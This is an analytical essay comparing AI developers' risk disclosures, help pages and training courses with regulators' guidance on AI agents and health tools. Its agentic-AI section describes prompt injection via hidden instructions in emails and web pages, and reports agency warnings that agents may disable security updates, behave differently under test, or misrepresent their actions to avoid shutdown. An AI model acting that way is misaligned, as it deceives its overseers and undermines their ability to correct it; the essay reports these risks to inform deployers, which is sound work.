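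Ball's strongest example concerns children. On its help page about age checks, Anthropic writes that it has "safety systems in place to detect if people under 18 may be using Claude". It also explains what happens to an account it disables and how the owner can prove their age. Ball reports that Anthropic told investors that minors had got past these systems, but found no such statement on the help page. On a second page, *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, Anthropic explains that it also uses age data from app stores, under new laws in certain US states, and that this is being introduced in stages. A careful parent could infer from this that some children still get through, but Anthropic could tell parents so directly in one sentence.

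That omission is hard to explain innocently. The fact isn't technical, doesn't require an expensive test, and would be of little use to a competitor. Anthropic may have worried that stating it would encourage teenagers to try to beat the age check, but a general statement that no check is perfect would hardly teach anyone how. The most likely reason is that lawyers reviewed the prospectus for anything that might lead to a lawsuit, and probably nobody reviewed the help pages in the same way.

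### What investors don't hear

The prospectus also has gaps, so a deployer who relied on it would get an incomplete picture of the risks. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the prospectus presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic. The company even counts its own frankness among them, warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The prospectus gives much less space to harms to other people that are unlikely to lead to a lawsuit or a lost sale.

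Overreliance is the clearest example. Chakravorti found that the filing mentions it once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Anthropic does acknowledge that human oversight can fail when staff are under pressure to be productive. Chakravorti has an interest here, having created a register of AI harms that the article recommends as a model for a second kind of disclosure. But the finding matches that of Rao and colleagues, who found that developers hardly mentioned overreliance in model cards either. The help page is more useful than the prospectus on this risk, because it at least tells users not to rely on Claude alone. So Ball's pattern doesn't hold for every risk. Investors learn more about events that could cost the company money, but users get more practical advice about mistakes they might make.

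Commentators also disagree about how candid the filing is on the most serious dangers. Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and Nolan thinks it may contain the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it as an attempt to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice", treats the problem of controlling AI as mostly routine, and ends up "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

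Both views can be right, because they start from different comparisons. Mills and Nolan compare the filing with those of other companies, none of which had warned of human extinction. Mowshowitz writes for people who already follow Anthropic and know what its leaders say elsewhere. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. A warning that AI "could pose" such a risk sounds mild next to that figure, and an investor who read only those words would not know that the chief executive considered the odds so high.

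A prospectus also has two conflicting purposes, to protect the company from lawsuits and to sell shares. Anthropic could serve both by covering many risks without dwelling on any, which is roughly what Mowshowitz describes. The theory predicts the same for product warnings written to limit liability. But the passages on the four break-ins and on minors are specific and unflattering, and a company that cared only about appearances would have kept them vague.

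### Whether OpenAI has filed one

A comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, would show whether the gaps are peculiar to Anthropic, but OpenAI hasn't yet published a prospectus. It submitted a draft to the SEC in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but companies can keep such drafts private while the regulator reviews them. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November its president, Greg Brockman, said that it expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

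US rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Anyone should therefore be able to repeat Ball's test on OpenAI before its shares go on sale. The test would be more convincing if two people chose and scored the disclosures separately. It would also help if they saved copies of the help pages before the filing appeared, to see whether OpenAI changed them afterwards.

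## Developers' advice beside regulators' advice

An AI developer writes both its prospectus for investors and its help pages for deployers. Public agencies also publish guidance on AI products, and they don't risk losing sales by being frank. Their advice is therefore a useful comparison, although they have interests of their own and usually know less about any one product.

### Choosing the documents

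AI agents that work in a company's email, files and software suit this comparison, because several large developers sell them and national security agencies have written about them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each publish safety advice for customers:

- Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* is a help page for people who use its office agent.
- OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) is for a customer's security, legal and IT staff. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* is a help article for the people who build and manage the agents.
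- Microsoft's *Application card* covers Copilot Cowork, which runs on Anthropic's models despite being a separate product from Claude Cowork.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the official document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with five other agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced it on May 1.

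The table applies the same five questions to each author. The sample of three companies and one official guide is small and hand-picked, so the answers can't show how common any practice is.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated, but covers changes made on October 6 | Overview: April 29, 2026. Help article: about October 2026 | Undated | May 1, 2026 |
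| Which risks does it name? | Hidden instructions from attackers, mistakes, exposure or loss of files | Data leaks, misuse of shared accounts, unwanted changes to data | Misread instructions, false or biased content, overreliance | Too much access, poor set-up, unexpected or deceptive behaviour, failures that spread, unclear accountability |
| Does it give a failure rate? | No | No | No | No |
| What remains after safeguards? | A "non-zero" chance of attack | Overview: no statement. Help article: limits of one safeguard | Content may still be false or biased, and complex tasks may fail | Organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly |
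| Whom does it make responsible? | The user, for everything Claude does on the user's behalf | Administrators and builders, who set the controls | Microsoft and its customers share responsibility, and users approve actions | The deployer must assign responsibility, but developers and vendors also have tasks |
| Does it advise against any use? | Yes, browser tasks that involve sensitive information | Yes, sensitive or high-impact apps in one risky set-up | Yes, medical decisions, legal filings and some payments without human checks | Yes, anything except low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |

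### Instructions from strangers

An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. This is called prompt injection, and Anthropic explains it clearly. The attack works only if the agent can both read outside material and do something harmful, so a customer can reduce the danger by restricting either ability.

OpenAI never mentions prompt injection in its overview, although it describes controls that would limit the damage, such as human approval before an agent changes anything. It discusses the problem openly elsewhere, including on a public page that gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into sharing bank statements. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, which the overview recommends for further reading, tells administrators to watch for prompt injection when they use a developer setting to add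 their own connections. But an IT manager who read only the overview would learn how to restrict an agent and miss one of the main reasons to do it.

On the card, Microsoft reports testing whether anyone could manipulate Copilot Cowork into unauthorised actions, such as emailing the wrong people, but it does not list manipulation as a limitation. Its plainest warning is in *Get started with Cowork*, an August 2026 page for people with personal accounts, which opens by warning that Copilot may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". In this case, ordinary users got a clearer warning than corporate customers, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The most likely explanation is that different teams wrote the two pages.

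### When the agent itself misbehaves

The agencies are much franker than the developers about agents that go wrong without an attacker. They describe an agent that has to keep a system running and so switches off security updates, which require a restart. They also warn that agents may behave differently during tests, or misrepresent their actions so that they aren't shut down.

None of the three developers tells customers in these documents that an agent might give a false account of its own actions. Anthropic knew about this risk, since it told investors that AI models, including its own, were getting better at circumventing oversight. The company may have judged such behaviour too rare in office work to belong on a help page, or wrongly assumed that users could do nothing about it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend comparing an agent's reports with system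 logs and preventing the agent from editing those logs.

Microsoft warns that people may accept wrong or incomplete output because the mistakes are hard to spot, and lists financial loss and physical harm among the possible results. The agencies point out that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, but they don't discuss staff who trust an agent too much. Microsoft also advises letting people appeal decisions about matters such as jobs or housing. These differences probably arise because security agencies study attacks and system failures, while Microsoft's card follows a standard format that covers the wider effects of AI. A company that read only the agencies' guide would be less prepared for careless approvals by its own staff.

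### Warnings without numbers

None of the guidance in the table gives a failure rate. The agencies had good reason to omit one, because they were writing about agents in general and didn't test a product. They also doubt the available tests, which can give different results after small changes in wording and capture only part of real working conditions.

Developers test their products. Microsoft names nine kinds of risk and safety tests that it ran on Copilot Cowork, as well as measures of whether the agent completed its tasks and used the correct recipients. It describes what a poor result would look like, such as a skipped step or an email to the wrong person, but gives no results for any of these tests. Its note on Dragon Copilot also leaves out test results.

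Anthropic's statement that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero" is honest but nearly useless for planning, since it would be true whether one attempt in ten succeeded or one in a billion. The company has been more exact before. When it began a trial of its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that test attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them.

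Those figures are far too old to describe the current product, and any new figure would also go out of date as attackers and models changed. A low rate could also make customers careless. Even so, unlike "non-zero", a result published with its date and a short description of the test would help a company decide whether to let an agent read email from outside the company.

### Who has to catch the mistake

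Anthropic makes users responsible for the messages Claude sends, the purchases it makes and the data it changes, including during scheduled tasks that run while they are away from the computer. It does explain that their control is limited. It says users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and advises them to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned. It also warns that nothing checks Claude's actions in the mode that skips approvals, although Claude still asks before it permanently deletes a file.

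Microsoft makes a stronger claim for human approval, writing that its approval system "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". But a user can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action for the rest of the conversation. Someone who selects it after one harmless email has consented to later emails without seeing them. The claim may be true in a narrow sense, but a manager could easily take it to mean that a person checks every message.

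In a summary that New Business republished, the NCSC also tells organisations that their own people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. It advises each organisation to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who can stop it. So a developer that gives customers responsibility isn't necessarily protecting its sales, since a government agency with nothing to sell gives much the same advice. The agency has good reason to give it, because only the deployer can decide what its agent may access.

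The agencies, however, ask more of developers. More than 40 of the roughly 100 recommendations from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are in the parts mainly for developers and vendors. They include keeping full logs by default, testing agents at different levels of autonomy, and making sure agents fail safely. A customer could use that list to question a supplier, who is unlikely to provide it. The agencies also protect themselves by accepting no liability for any loss that results from relying on their guidance, much as Microsoft does in its note on Dragon Copilot.

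### Advice not to use an agent

Developers and regulators differ most over when not to use an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process is needed, since dropping it may be safer than automating it. The NCSC says in its summary that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

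Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what the developers promote. Few companies have an email system with nothing sensitive in it, yet Microsoft suggests Copilot Cowork for managing inboxes and writing to stakeholders. OpenAI suggests its agents could process and route procurement and approval requests. The agencies use procurement as a cautionary example, in which a company gives an agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an intruder who takes over a minor tool uses that access to alter contracts and approve payments.

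The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Routing a request is less risky than approving a payment, and OpenAI's agents ask for approval by default before they change anything. OpenAI also advises builders to grant only the access that an agent needs. In both documents, though, OpenAI mostly explains how to use agents more safely and leaves customers to work out which jobs they shouldn't give to an agent.

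Developers sometimes discourage use of their own products. Anthropic sells an agent that can work in a web browser, but "strongly" advises customers not to use it to handle sensitive information in the browser. It also advises against scheduling tasks that make purchases or send messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* tells readers to check that their task needs an agent, because otherwise "a deterministic solution may suffice", meaning software that follows fixed rules. That advice could lose OpenAI some business, although a customer whose agent project fails may bring in even less.

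Anthropic's warning about browsers also protects Anthropic. Many people bank, shop and do office work in a browser, so some customers will ignore the warning, and if they sue, the company can point out that it warned them. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since the agencies, which face no such lawsuits, recommend an even stricter limit.

### What developers explain better

The developer's instructions are usually more helpful than the official guide for someone setting up one of these products. Anthropic tells users to create a separate folder for Claude, and warns that the setting that restricts internet access doesn't cover web searches or the Chrome extension. OpenAI explains that an agent in the messaging service Slack has to use a shared connection, so colleagues may be able to act through the account of whoever set it up. It also admits that its limits on what an agent may ask an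 app to do don't filter what the app sends back. An outside agency would struggle to discover these details, and their disclosure is evidence against the idea that developers describe only their products' strengths.

The official guide is much harder to apply. Most small companies can't follow some of its recommendations, such as requiring agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. A small firm that has already bought an agent needs to know which settings to change today, even if the agencies could reply that a company unable to secure an agent shouldn't give it important work.

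Developers can also update their advice more quickly. Anthropic's page covers product changes it made in October. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC issued new advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without authorisation. The NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, because these can fail or an attacker may get around them. This advice was interim, and according to DIGIT the NCSC expects good practice to change as the evidence develops. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has published a report on agents but states that it is not guidance.

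Developers aren't guaranteed to publish advice quickly either. OpenAI dated its overview April 29, two days before the agencies published theirs and well before the NCSC's August advice.

Some deployers write their own usage guidance. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* largely repeats Anthropic's advice for staff, so any gap in the original can carry over. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, which describes an early trial version, is more critical. It lists the lack of an audit trail, a single on-off switch for the whole organisation, and cases in which the agent deleted files that users wanted to keep. Anthropic has since described ways to monitor the agent and a permission prompt before permanent deletion, so parts of Syracuse's list are probably out of date. Deployers can evidently identify problems that matter to an IT department, but they have to keep checking whether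 those problems still exist.

### The agencies' own interests

A security agency has reason to be cautious, because it may be blamed for a serious breach but will get no credit for the hours an AI agent saves. It also loses nothing by telling companies not to use agents for sensitive tasks. The advice to use agents only for low-risk work may still be sensible, but the agencies don't estimate what companies would lose by following it.

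Governments also want companies to adopt AI. In its May summary, the NCSC says it is encouraging "responsible, thoughtful, and scalable adoption". *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces joint work with the NCSC on how AI could bring "game-changing improvements for defence". An agency that promotes a technology may soften its warnings about it. The joint guidance shows little sign of this, as it tells organisations to put containing risks ahead of efficiency gains.

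The agencies have no stake in sales, but some of their knowledge still depends on what developers choose to tell them. They recommend working with major AI developers to collect information about threats because their own knowledge of attacks on agents is incomplete.

### Note-taking tools and health chatbots

In healthcare, the amount of official advice deployers get varies by country. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, published guidance on AI note-taking tools in April 2025. It warned of errors in the notes, told organisations to assess clinical safety and data protection before using a tool, and warned that they could still be liable for claims over its use. In June 2025 it cautioned them against tools that didn't meet its standards. Some of these tools were already widely used.

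The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives hospitals much less help with these tools. It regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law excludes software that only supports administration, so note-taking tools have generally reached US hospitals without FDA review. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which helps manufacturers determine which software counts as a device but doesn't cover how a hospital should check a draft note. A US hospital that buys Dragon Copilot therefore depends more on Microsoft's account of the tool than an English hospital would.

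Microsoft and NHS England both acknowledge that the notes can contain errors, and both leave important checks to the organisation using the tool. NHS England's advice is more useful when a hospital is buying a tool, because NHS England can tell hospitals to avoid a product. A developer can set limits on its own tool but is unlikely to tell customers to choose a competitor's.

NHS England also has mixed interests. When the guidance came out, the UK government was promoting note-taking tools as a way to speed up appointments, so officials wanted hospitals to adopt the technology they were warning about. Officials later warned about substandard tools, which suggests that this interest didn't stop them from raising problems. But they did so after clinicians had started using such tools, and a developer could have told its customers earlier that its own product lacked the necessary approvals.

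The closest thing to an independent warning about chatbots that answer health questions comes from ECRI, a US non-profit that studies patient safety. In January 2026 it ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of health technology hazards. It reported that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. One had approved an electrode position that could have burned a patient during surgery.

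Microsoft warns on its card for Copilot Cowork that using the agent to diagnose patients or prescribe drugs could cause significant harm. OpenAI likewise states in its disclaimer for ChatGPT Health what the product isn't for. ECRI gives examples of what can happen when people use a chatbot for those purposes anyway, and these are probably more persuasive to a worried patient or a busy nurse.

ECRI's examples don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes, and they concern chatbots in general, so they can't be used to judge ChatGPT Health. ECRI has less reason than a developer to play down the danger, but it sells memberships and advice to hospitals, and an alarming list brings it attention, so it has some reason to choose memorable cases.

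### Why the wording can't reveal the motive

A customer who read only OpenAI's overview would not come across prompt injection, and one who read only Microsoft's card would not learn how often Copilot Cowork emails the wrong person. Both omissions matter to a deployer, whatever the reason for them.

Like the developers, the agencies publish no failure rates and give deployers a great deal of responsibility, so neither feature is proof of commercial bias. The comparison is imperfect, because the agencies had no test results to withhold. Microsoft had run tests, which makes its omission of the results more suspicious, but it may have thought the figures would mislead customers whose work differed from the test tasks.

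The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's overview. The company may have left out prompt injection because the document ends by inviting readers to contact its sales team, and describing a frightening attack would discourage them. Or its staff may have thought that a guide to controls didn't need to explain an attack that OpenAI describes elsewhere. The page would be the same either way, so an outsider would need to see the earlier drafts or talk to the people who edited them to know which explanation is right.

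## Training courses that developers write or pay for

Many people who use AI at work will never read a model card or a security overview. They are more likely to learn about a system's limits from a course, and developers write many of those courses and pay for others.

The largest developers all offer free lessons. OpenAI runs an online academy and in 2025 set a target of certifying 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. Anthropic teaches what it calls AI fluency, and Google has a two-hour course for teachers. Microsoft Elevate, a $4 billion programme for schools and non-profits, includes donated software and cloud services as well as training.

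Free courses fill a gap in teacher training. The research organisation RAND found that 48 percent of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by the fall of 2024, up from 23 percent a year earlier, as Education Week (2025) reported. According to K-12 Dive, 67 percent of low-poverty districts offered training, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty ones. A company's course may therefore be the only one available to a teacher in a poor district.

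### A legal duty that creates demand

European employers have a further reason to look for courses. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It originally required developers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge to use AI with an understanding of its risks.

The European Commission proposed replacing the AI literacy duty with voluntary measures that governments would encourage, but two committees of the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to keep it, according to law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026). The final amendments took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Developers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to guarantee that each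 person reaches a certain level. AI Campus welcomes this outcome in *EU AI Act* (2026), though as a German learning platform it has an interest in the demand for courses. National authorities were due to begin enforcing the duty on August 3, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*.

Giving staff the developer's manual probably won't be enough to satisfy Article 4. The Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, which predates the amendments, warned that relying on a system's instructions for use "might be ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. But Article 4 doesn't require the training to come from someone independent of the developer. A hospital could decide that Microsoft's written note on Dragon Copilot is inadequate training and then send its doctors to a Microsoft course. The amended article's softer wording may also lead employers to choose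 the cheapest course with a certificate, which will often be the vendor's.

### The teachers' academy

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a union with 1.8 million members, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction. The union runs the academy with its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, and aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years.

Three developers supply the academy's $23 million budget. Microsoft gives $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), a hostile account from the far left. OpenAI confirms its share, which consists of $8 million in cash and $2 million in in-kind support such as engineering help, computing access and technical guidance.

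If the academy meets its target, the budget comes to $57.50 per teacher. That could pay for webinars and some group sessions, but not for much individual coaching. By about May 2026, the UFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction* page listed more than 20 courses since September 2025. It didn't include the number of people who had taken them, so progress towards the target of 400,000 teachers is hard to judge.

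The union states in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *About the AI Academy* that it "retains full control over content and messaging". Sparks (2026), in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*, describes teachers training other teachers with limited support from developers. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. Weingarten has a reason to defend the arrangement, but she would be embarrassed if a trainer publicly contradicted her.

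At the same event, Weingarten called for bans on AI tools for elementary pupils and on companion chatbots for children under 16, and for a tax on large technology companies (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). These proposals would cost the academy's funders business, so they are good evidence that the union can still oppose its funders, but they don't show what its trainers tell teachers.

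The course list suggests that the lessons cover at least some of AI's limitations and dangers. Some critics had expected propaganda, and Truthdig's *Randi Weingarten's AI Betrayal* predicted that the companies "certainly won't highlight its limitations, dangers or environmental toll". One of the four courses the UFT names is about critical thinking and "cognitive offloading", which means letting a machine do one's thinking. Teachers can also earn credentials in ethics and safety, and in writing prompts for lesson design. None of the titles the UFT names is about turning down an AI product, but it doesn't name most of its 20 or more courses, and a general course could cover the subject.

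In March 2026 about 50 teachers attended a session in New York on building AI agents, which they hoped to use for tasks such as planning lessons for pupils with disabilities and writing to parents. A team lead at Microsoft Elevate told Sparks that teachers can make an agent less likely to invent information by limiting the sources it uses. Sparks also cites unnamed experts who warn that teachers who have an agent write to parents may remember less about their pupils. Deployers need both pieces of advice, but a developer has a much stronger incentive to teach the first because it helps people use the product more.

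Having three rival funders reduces the risk that the training will favor one company's product. If a trainer praised only Microsoft's Copilot, OpenAI and Anthropic would have reason to complain. The funders compete for the same teachers, and one teacher at the March session had recently switched from OpenAI's ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude over privacy concerns. But all three companies benefit when teachers use more AI, so their rivalry does not protect a trainer who advises using less of it.

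### Why the union took the money

Weingarten explained the decision at an event that OpenAI hosted and published as *Building an AI-Ready Workforce* (2026). She said some school systems had given teachers a new tool that failed on its first day, while others had kept AI out, leaving pupils far ahead of their teachers. One webinar drew 1,200 sign-ups, and the union couldn't teach everyone who wanted training. She also stressed that the union had chosen its partners, and that there were "some really bad players" in the business.

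The AFT didn't expect the government to step in. In an email to members, it pointed to the Trump administration's hostility to public education and concluded that "No one is going to help us but us". New York City's schools were also slow to issue formal guidance on AI. They had planned to publish it in March 2026, but it wasn't out when the teachers met on March 18.

These are strong reasons for a union to accept imperfect help, but the union doesn't seem to believe that company money is harmless. Its May plan asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers. In its July 2026 resolution, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the AFT promoted the academy as "trusted" and "educator-led", but also called for research on AI "free from corporate influence or industry funding".

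Kyle DeAngelis and another UFT chapter leader complained in *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten* (2025) that the union had launched the academy with little input from ordinary members. The union replies on the academy's website that educators shape the curriculum and test the tools. Both could be true if the union consulted members about lessons only after settling the deal with the companies.

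The partnership has also given the union some influence over its funders. Weingarten said in May that the funders were slow to accept the academy's standards on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products. Microsoft signed an agreement on those standards in September, and AFT (2026) announced one with Anthropic in November. The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) forbids a company to train its models on data from students or teachers, with a narrow exception for safety. However, it lasts two years, districts have to ask for its protections, and it doesn't cover general-purpose products that schools also use or what the academy teaches.

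### A developer's course and an independent framework

We can compare Anthropic's 2025 course *AI Fluency* with the 2024 *AI Competency Framework for Teachers* from UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, to see whether a developer teaches different things from an independent body. Anthropic developed its course with two academics, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, and has adapted it for educators. UNESCO's document is a plan from which governments and colleges can build courses, so we can compare their intended content but not how long a class spends on it.

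| | Anthropic's *AI Fluency* | UNESCO's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four skills: delegation, description, discernment and diligence | 15 skills in five areas, at three levels |
| Using the product | Description: telling the AI clearly what is wanted | Nine skills on how AI works, teaching with it, and using it for professional development |
| Checking its output | Discernment: judging the AI's answers and how it reached them | Part of safe and responsible use, and of human accountability |
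| Deciding not to use it | Delegation: deciding which work people should do and which to give to AI | Part of human agency, which covers keeping people in charge of decisions |

Anthropic's course compares fairly well. It has a separate heading for checking, and a teacher who takes delegation seriously will sometimes conclude that a task isn't suitable for AI. UNESCO has no sales to protect, yet nine of its 15 skills concern understanding and using AI. Like Anthropic's course, the *AI Literacy Framework* that the OECD and the European Commission drafted for schools in 2025 covers deciding whether to use AI for a task at all.

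The clearest difference is that UNESCO wants teachers to understand that decisions by those who create AI, including companies, affect people's rights and autonomy, while Anthropic's four skills include nothing equivalent. They prepare a teacher to ask whether Claude should mark a particular essay, but not whether the school should depend on Anthropic, what a contract should contain, or why a company might want teachers to learn on its product. The omission may be innocent, since most teachers don't sign contracts and a short course has to leave things out. But heads of schools and members of AI committees take such courses too, and they have to answer those questions.

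Some independent alternatives to developers' own courses also involve company money. The OECD and the Commission had help from Code.org, an American non-profit whose donors have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. aiEDU, a non-profit that trains teachers, lists Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, among its funders in its *AI Readiness Report January 2026* (2026).

### What happened when drug companies taught doctors

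Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the content of developers' AI courses with that of independent ones, or tests whether people who take them catch more errors. The closest comparison that researchers have measured is continuing medical education, the courses doctors take to keep up to date. Drug companies have helped pay for these courses for decades.

In *The Impact of Drug Company Funding on the Content of Continuing Medical Education* (1986), Marjorie Bowman compared the content of two courses on the same class of heart drugs, each funded by the maker of a different drug, and found that each course favoured its sponsor's product. For *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding of Continuing Medical Education* (1988), Bowman and Pearle asked doctors what they prescribed before and six months after three courses, each with a single sponsor.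 Prescriptions generally rose most for the sponsors' drugs, though they also rose for related drugs. The doctors reported their own prescribing, so the figures may not be exact.

*The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns* (Orlowski and Wateska, 1992) examined drug use at a hospital where two drug companies had each invited ten doctors to an all-expenses-paid symposium at a holiday resort. The study compared the hospital pharmacy's records for the 22 months before each trip and the 17 months after it. Average use of one company's drug rose from 81 units to 272, and average use of the other's rose from 34 to 87. Use at similar hospitals across the country did not follow the same pattern. Most of the doctors had said that the trip wouldn't affect what they prescribed.

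That last finding is the most relevant to training courses on AI because it suggests that people are poor judges of whether a sponsor has influenced them. So a teacher's assurance that a company-funded course felt balanced is weak evidence that it was. But the study was small, didn't assign doctors to the trips at random, and can't separate the effect of the lectures from that of a free holiday, which has no equivalent in a webinar for teachers.

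The evidence on medical courses is also more disputed than these results suggest. Cervero and He reviewed it in 2008 for the body that accredits such courses in the United States, and concluded that it neither supported nor refuted the claim that company funding biases them. The accreditor had a stake in the answer, but the reviewers were right that there were few studies and most were old. Accreditors had also tightened their rules since Bowman's work, and no longer let sponsors control the content. The teachers' union says its academy keeps a similar separation between sponsors and content, though no outside accreditor enforces it.

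Training in AI also differs from these courses because learners need the developer's knowledge. A doctor choosing between rival drugs can do without a lecture from either manufacturer, but someone learning to use Copilot needs to know which buttons to press and which settings are risky, and Microsoft knows that best. A bias towards the sponsor's product is hardly a fault in a course about that product. It would be more worrying if the course encouraged people to use AI for jobs they would do better themselves. The medical studies provide less evidence about this risk because they mostly measured a switch from one drug to another.

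Doctors also decide what to prescribe, whereas a school district usually buys the software its teachers use. A course might change how often a teacher uses Claude without changing what the district pays. The developer may benefit years later, when teachers who learned on its product ask for it.

Orlowski and Wateska could do their study because the hospital pharmacy, which had no stake in either drug, kept a record of every dose. Developers hold most of the equivalent records for AI, but a large school district could collect its own. It could assign teachers at random to a company's course, an independent course or a later start date, then give them all the same AI-written lesson plans with planted errors. The number of errors they caught and the number of tasks they chose to do without AI would be better measures of a course than its list of topics.

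## What the people who write and read the documents say

It is seldom clear from a document why something was left out, so researchers have interviewed the developers who write them. Some admit to playing down awkward subjects, while others say they are confused about what they should report. Interviews with buyers suggest that many get little use from the documents, partly because they don't always ask for them.

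### What developers admit to

Reuel and colleagues, whose counts showed developers reporting less about bias and environmental impact than before, also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation.

One interviewee, who worked on model design at a US company, said that bias received reasonable attention but wasn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The interviewee added that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another, who developed tests at a Canadian company, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

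These remarks are close to admissions of selective disclosure, but both are ambiguous. To "downplay" bias could mean running fewer tests or hiding the results, and only hiding the results would be selective disclosure. The interviewee in Canada was talking about companies in general and may have been guessing about other people's motives. The reference to politics also suggests a pressure that has little to do with concealing faults from customers, although a hospital that wants to know about bias doesn't get the information either way.

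Concern for their reputation can also lead companies to test their models. The US model designer said that sensitive content, such as hate speech, gets "very intensive evaluation". One of the academics said that companies already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation, but see bias as less connected to it.

Interviewees also gave more innocent reasons for the gaps. The same academic said that bias depends so much on context that good tests don't exist. An employee of a company in France described how long it takes to design new tests. Another interviewee pointed out that some operators won't reveal where their data centres are, which a developer needs to know to work out a model's environmental impact.

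The method may have encouraged critical answers. Interviewers were to show people charts of the trends before asking for explanations, and one of the researchers chose which quotations to publish. Reuel and colleagues also prepared a more direct question about whether the interviewee's organisation had run evaluations it didn't report, and why. Interviewers could skip that part, and none of the quotations in the paper's results answers the question.

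### Developers who don't know what to write

*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more sympathetic account. The researchers interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models, which produce text, images or speech, on Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub. The developers worked in companies, in universities or on their own, and most adapted existing models. The researchers attribute the gaps in the developers' documents to uncertainty about what to document, how to measure it and whose job it is.

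To document a model that interprets images, one developer tested it for gender, race and age bias with FairFace, an established test, because it was easy to run and other people used it. The developer didn't test how often the model invented things, having rarely seen companies report that. Custom seems to have mattered more than what users needed to know. Another developer doubted that anyone read the results, because a long section on bias and limitations had drawn no comments.

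No good test of storytelling existed, so one developer of story-writing models gave successive versions the same prompt and compared what they wrote. Its model card had no standard test results, because "You don't need math QA benchmarks for story writing" (QA means question answering). A university team knew that its model invented facts but not how often, so it could only offer a general warning. This lack of measurements is an innocent explanation for vague wording, but only where the developer has no test results to publish.

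The third uncertainty, about who is responsible, arises because one developer often builds on another's model or data. One interviewee knew that a model might treat men and women differently but saw no need to report it, because the training data was public and other people might be checking it. Another developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card so that people would know "we are not liable for anything". Tang and colleagues treat the disclaimer as an example of this uncertainty, but it looks at least as much like an attempt to avoid liability.

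According to Tang and colleagues, earlier interview studies by Heger and colleagues and by Chang and Custis found that people generally knew what good documentation should contain but lacked clear guidelines, incentives or support from managers. Tang and colleagues argue that generative models have created a deeper problem, because experts often disagree about what counts as a correct or harmless answer. The change may be smaller than they suggest, since the people Heger and colleagues interviewed already had trouble deciding whom they were writing for and how much detail to include.

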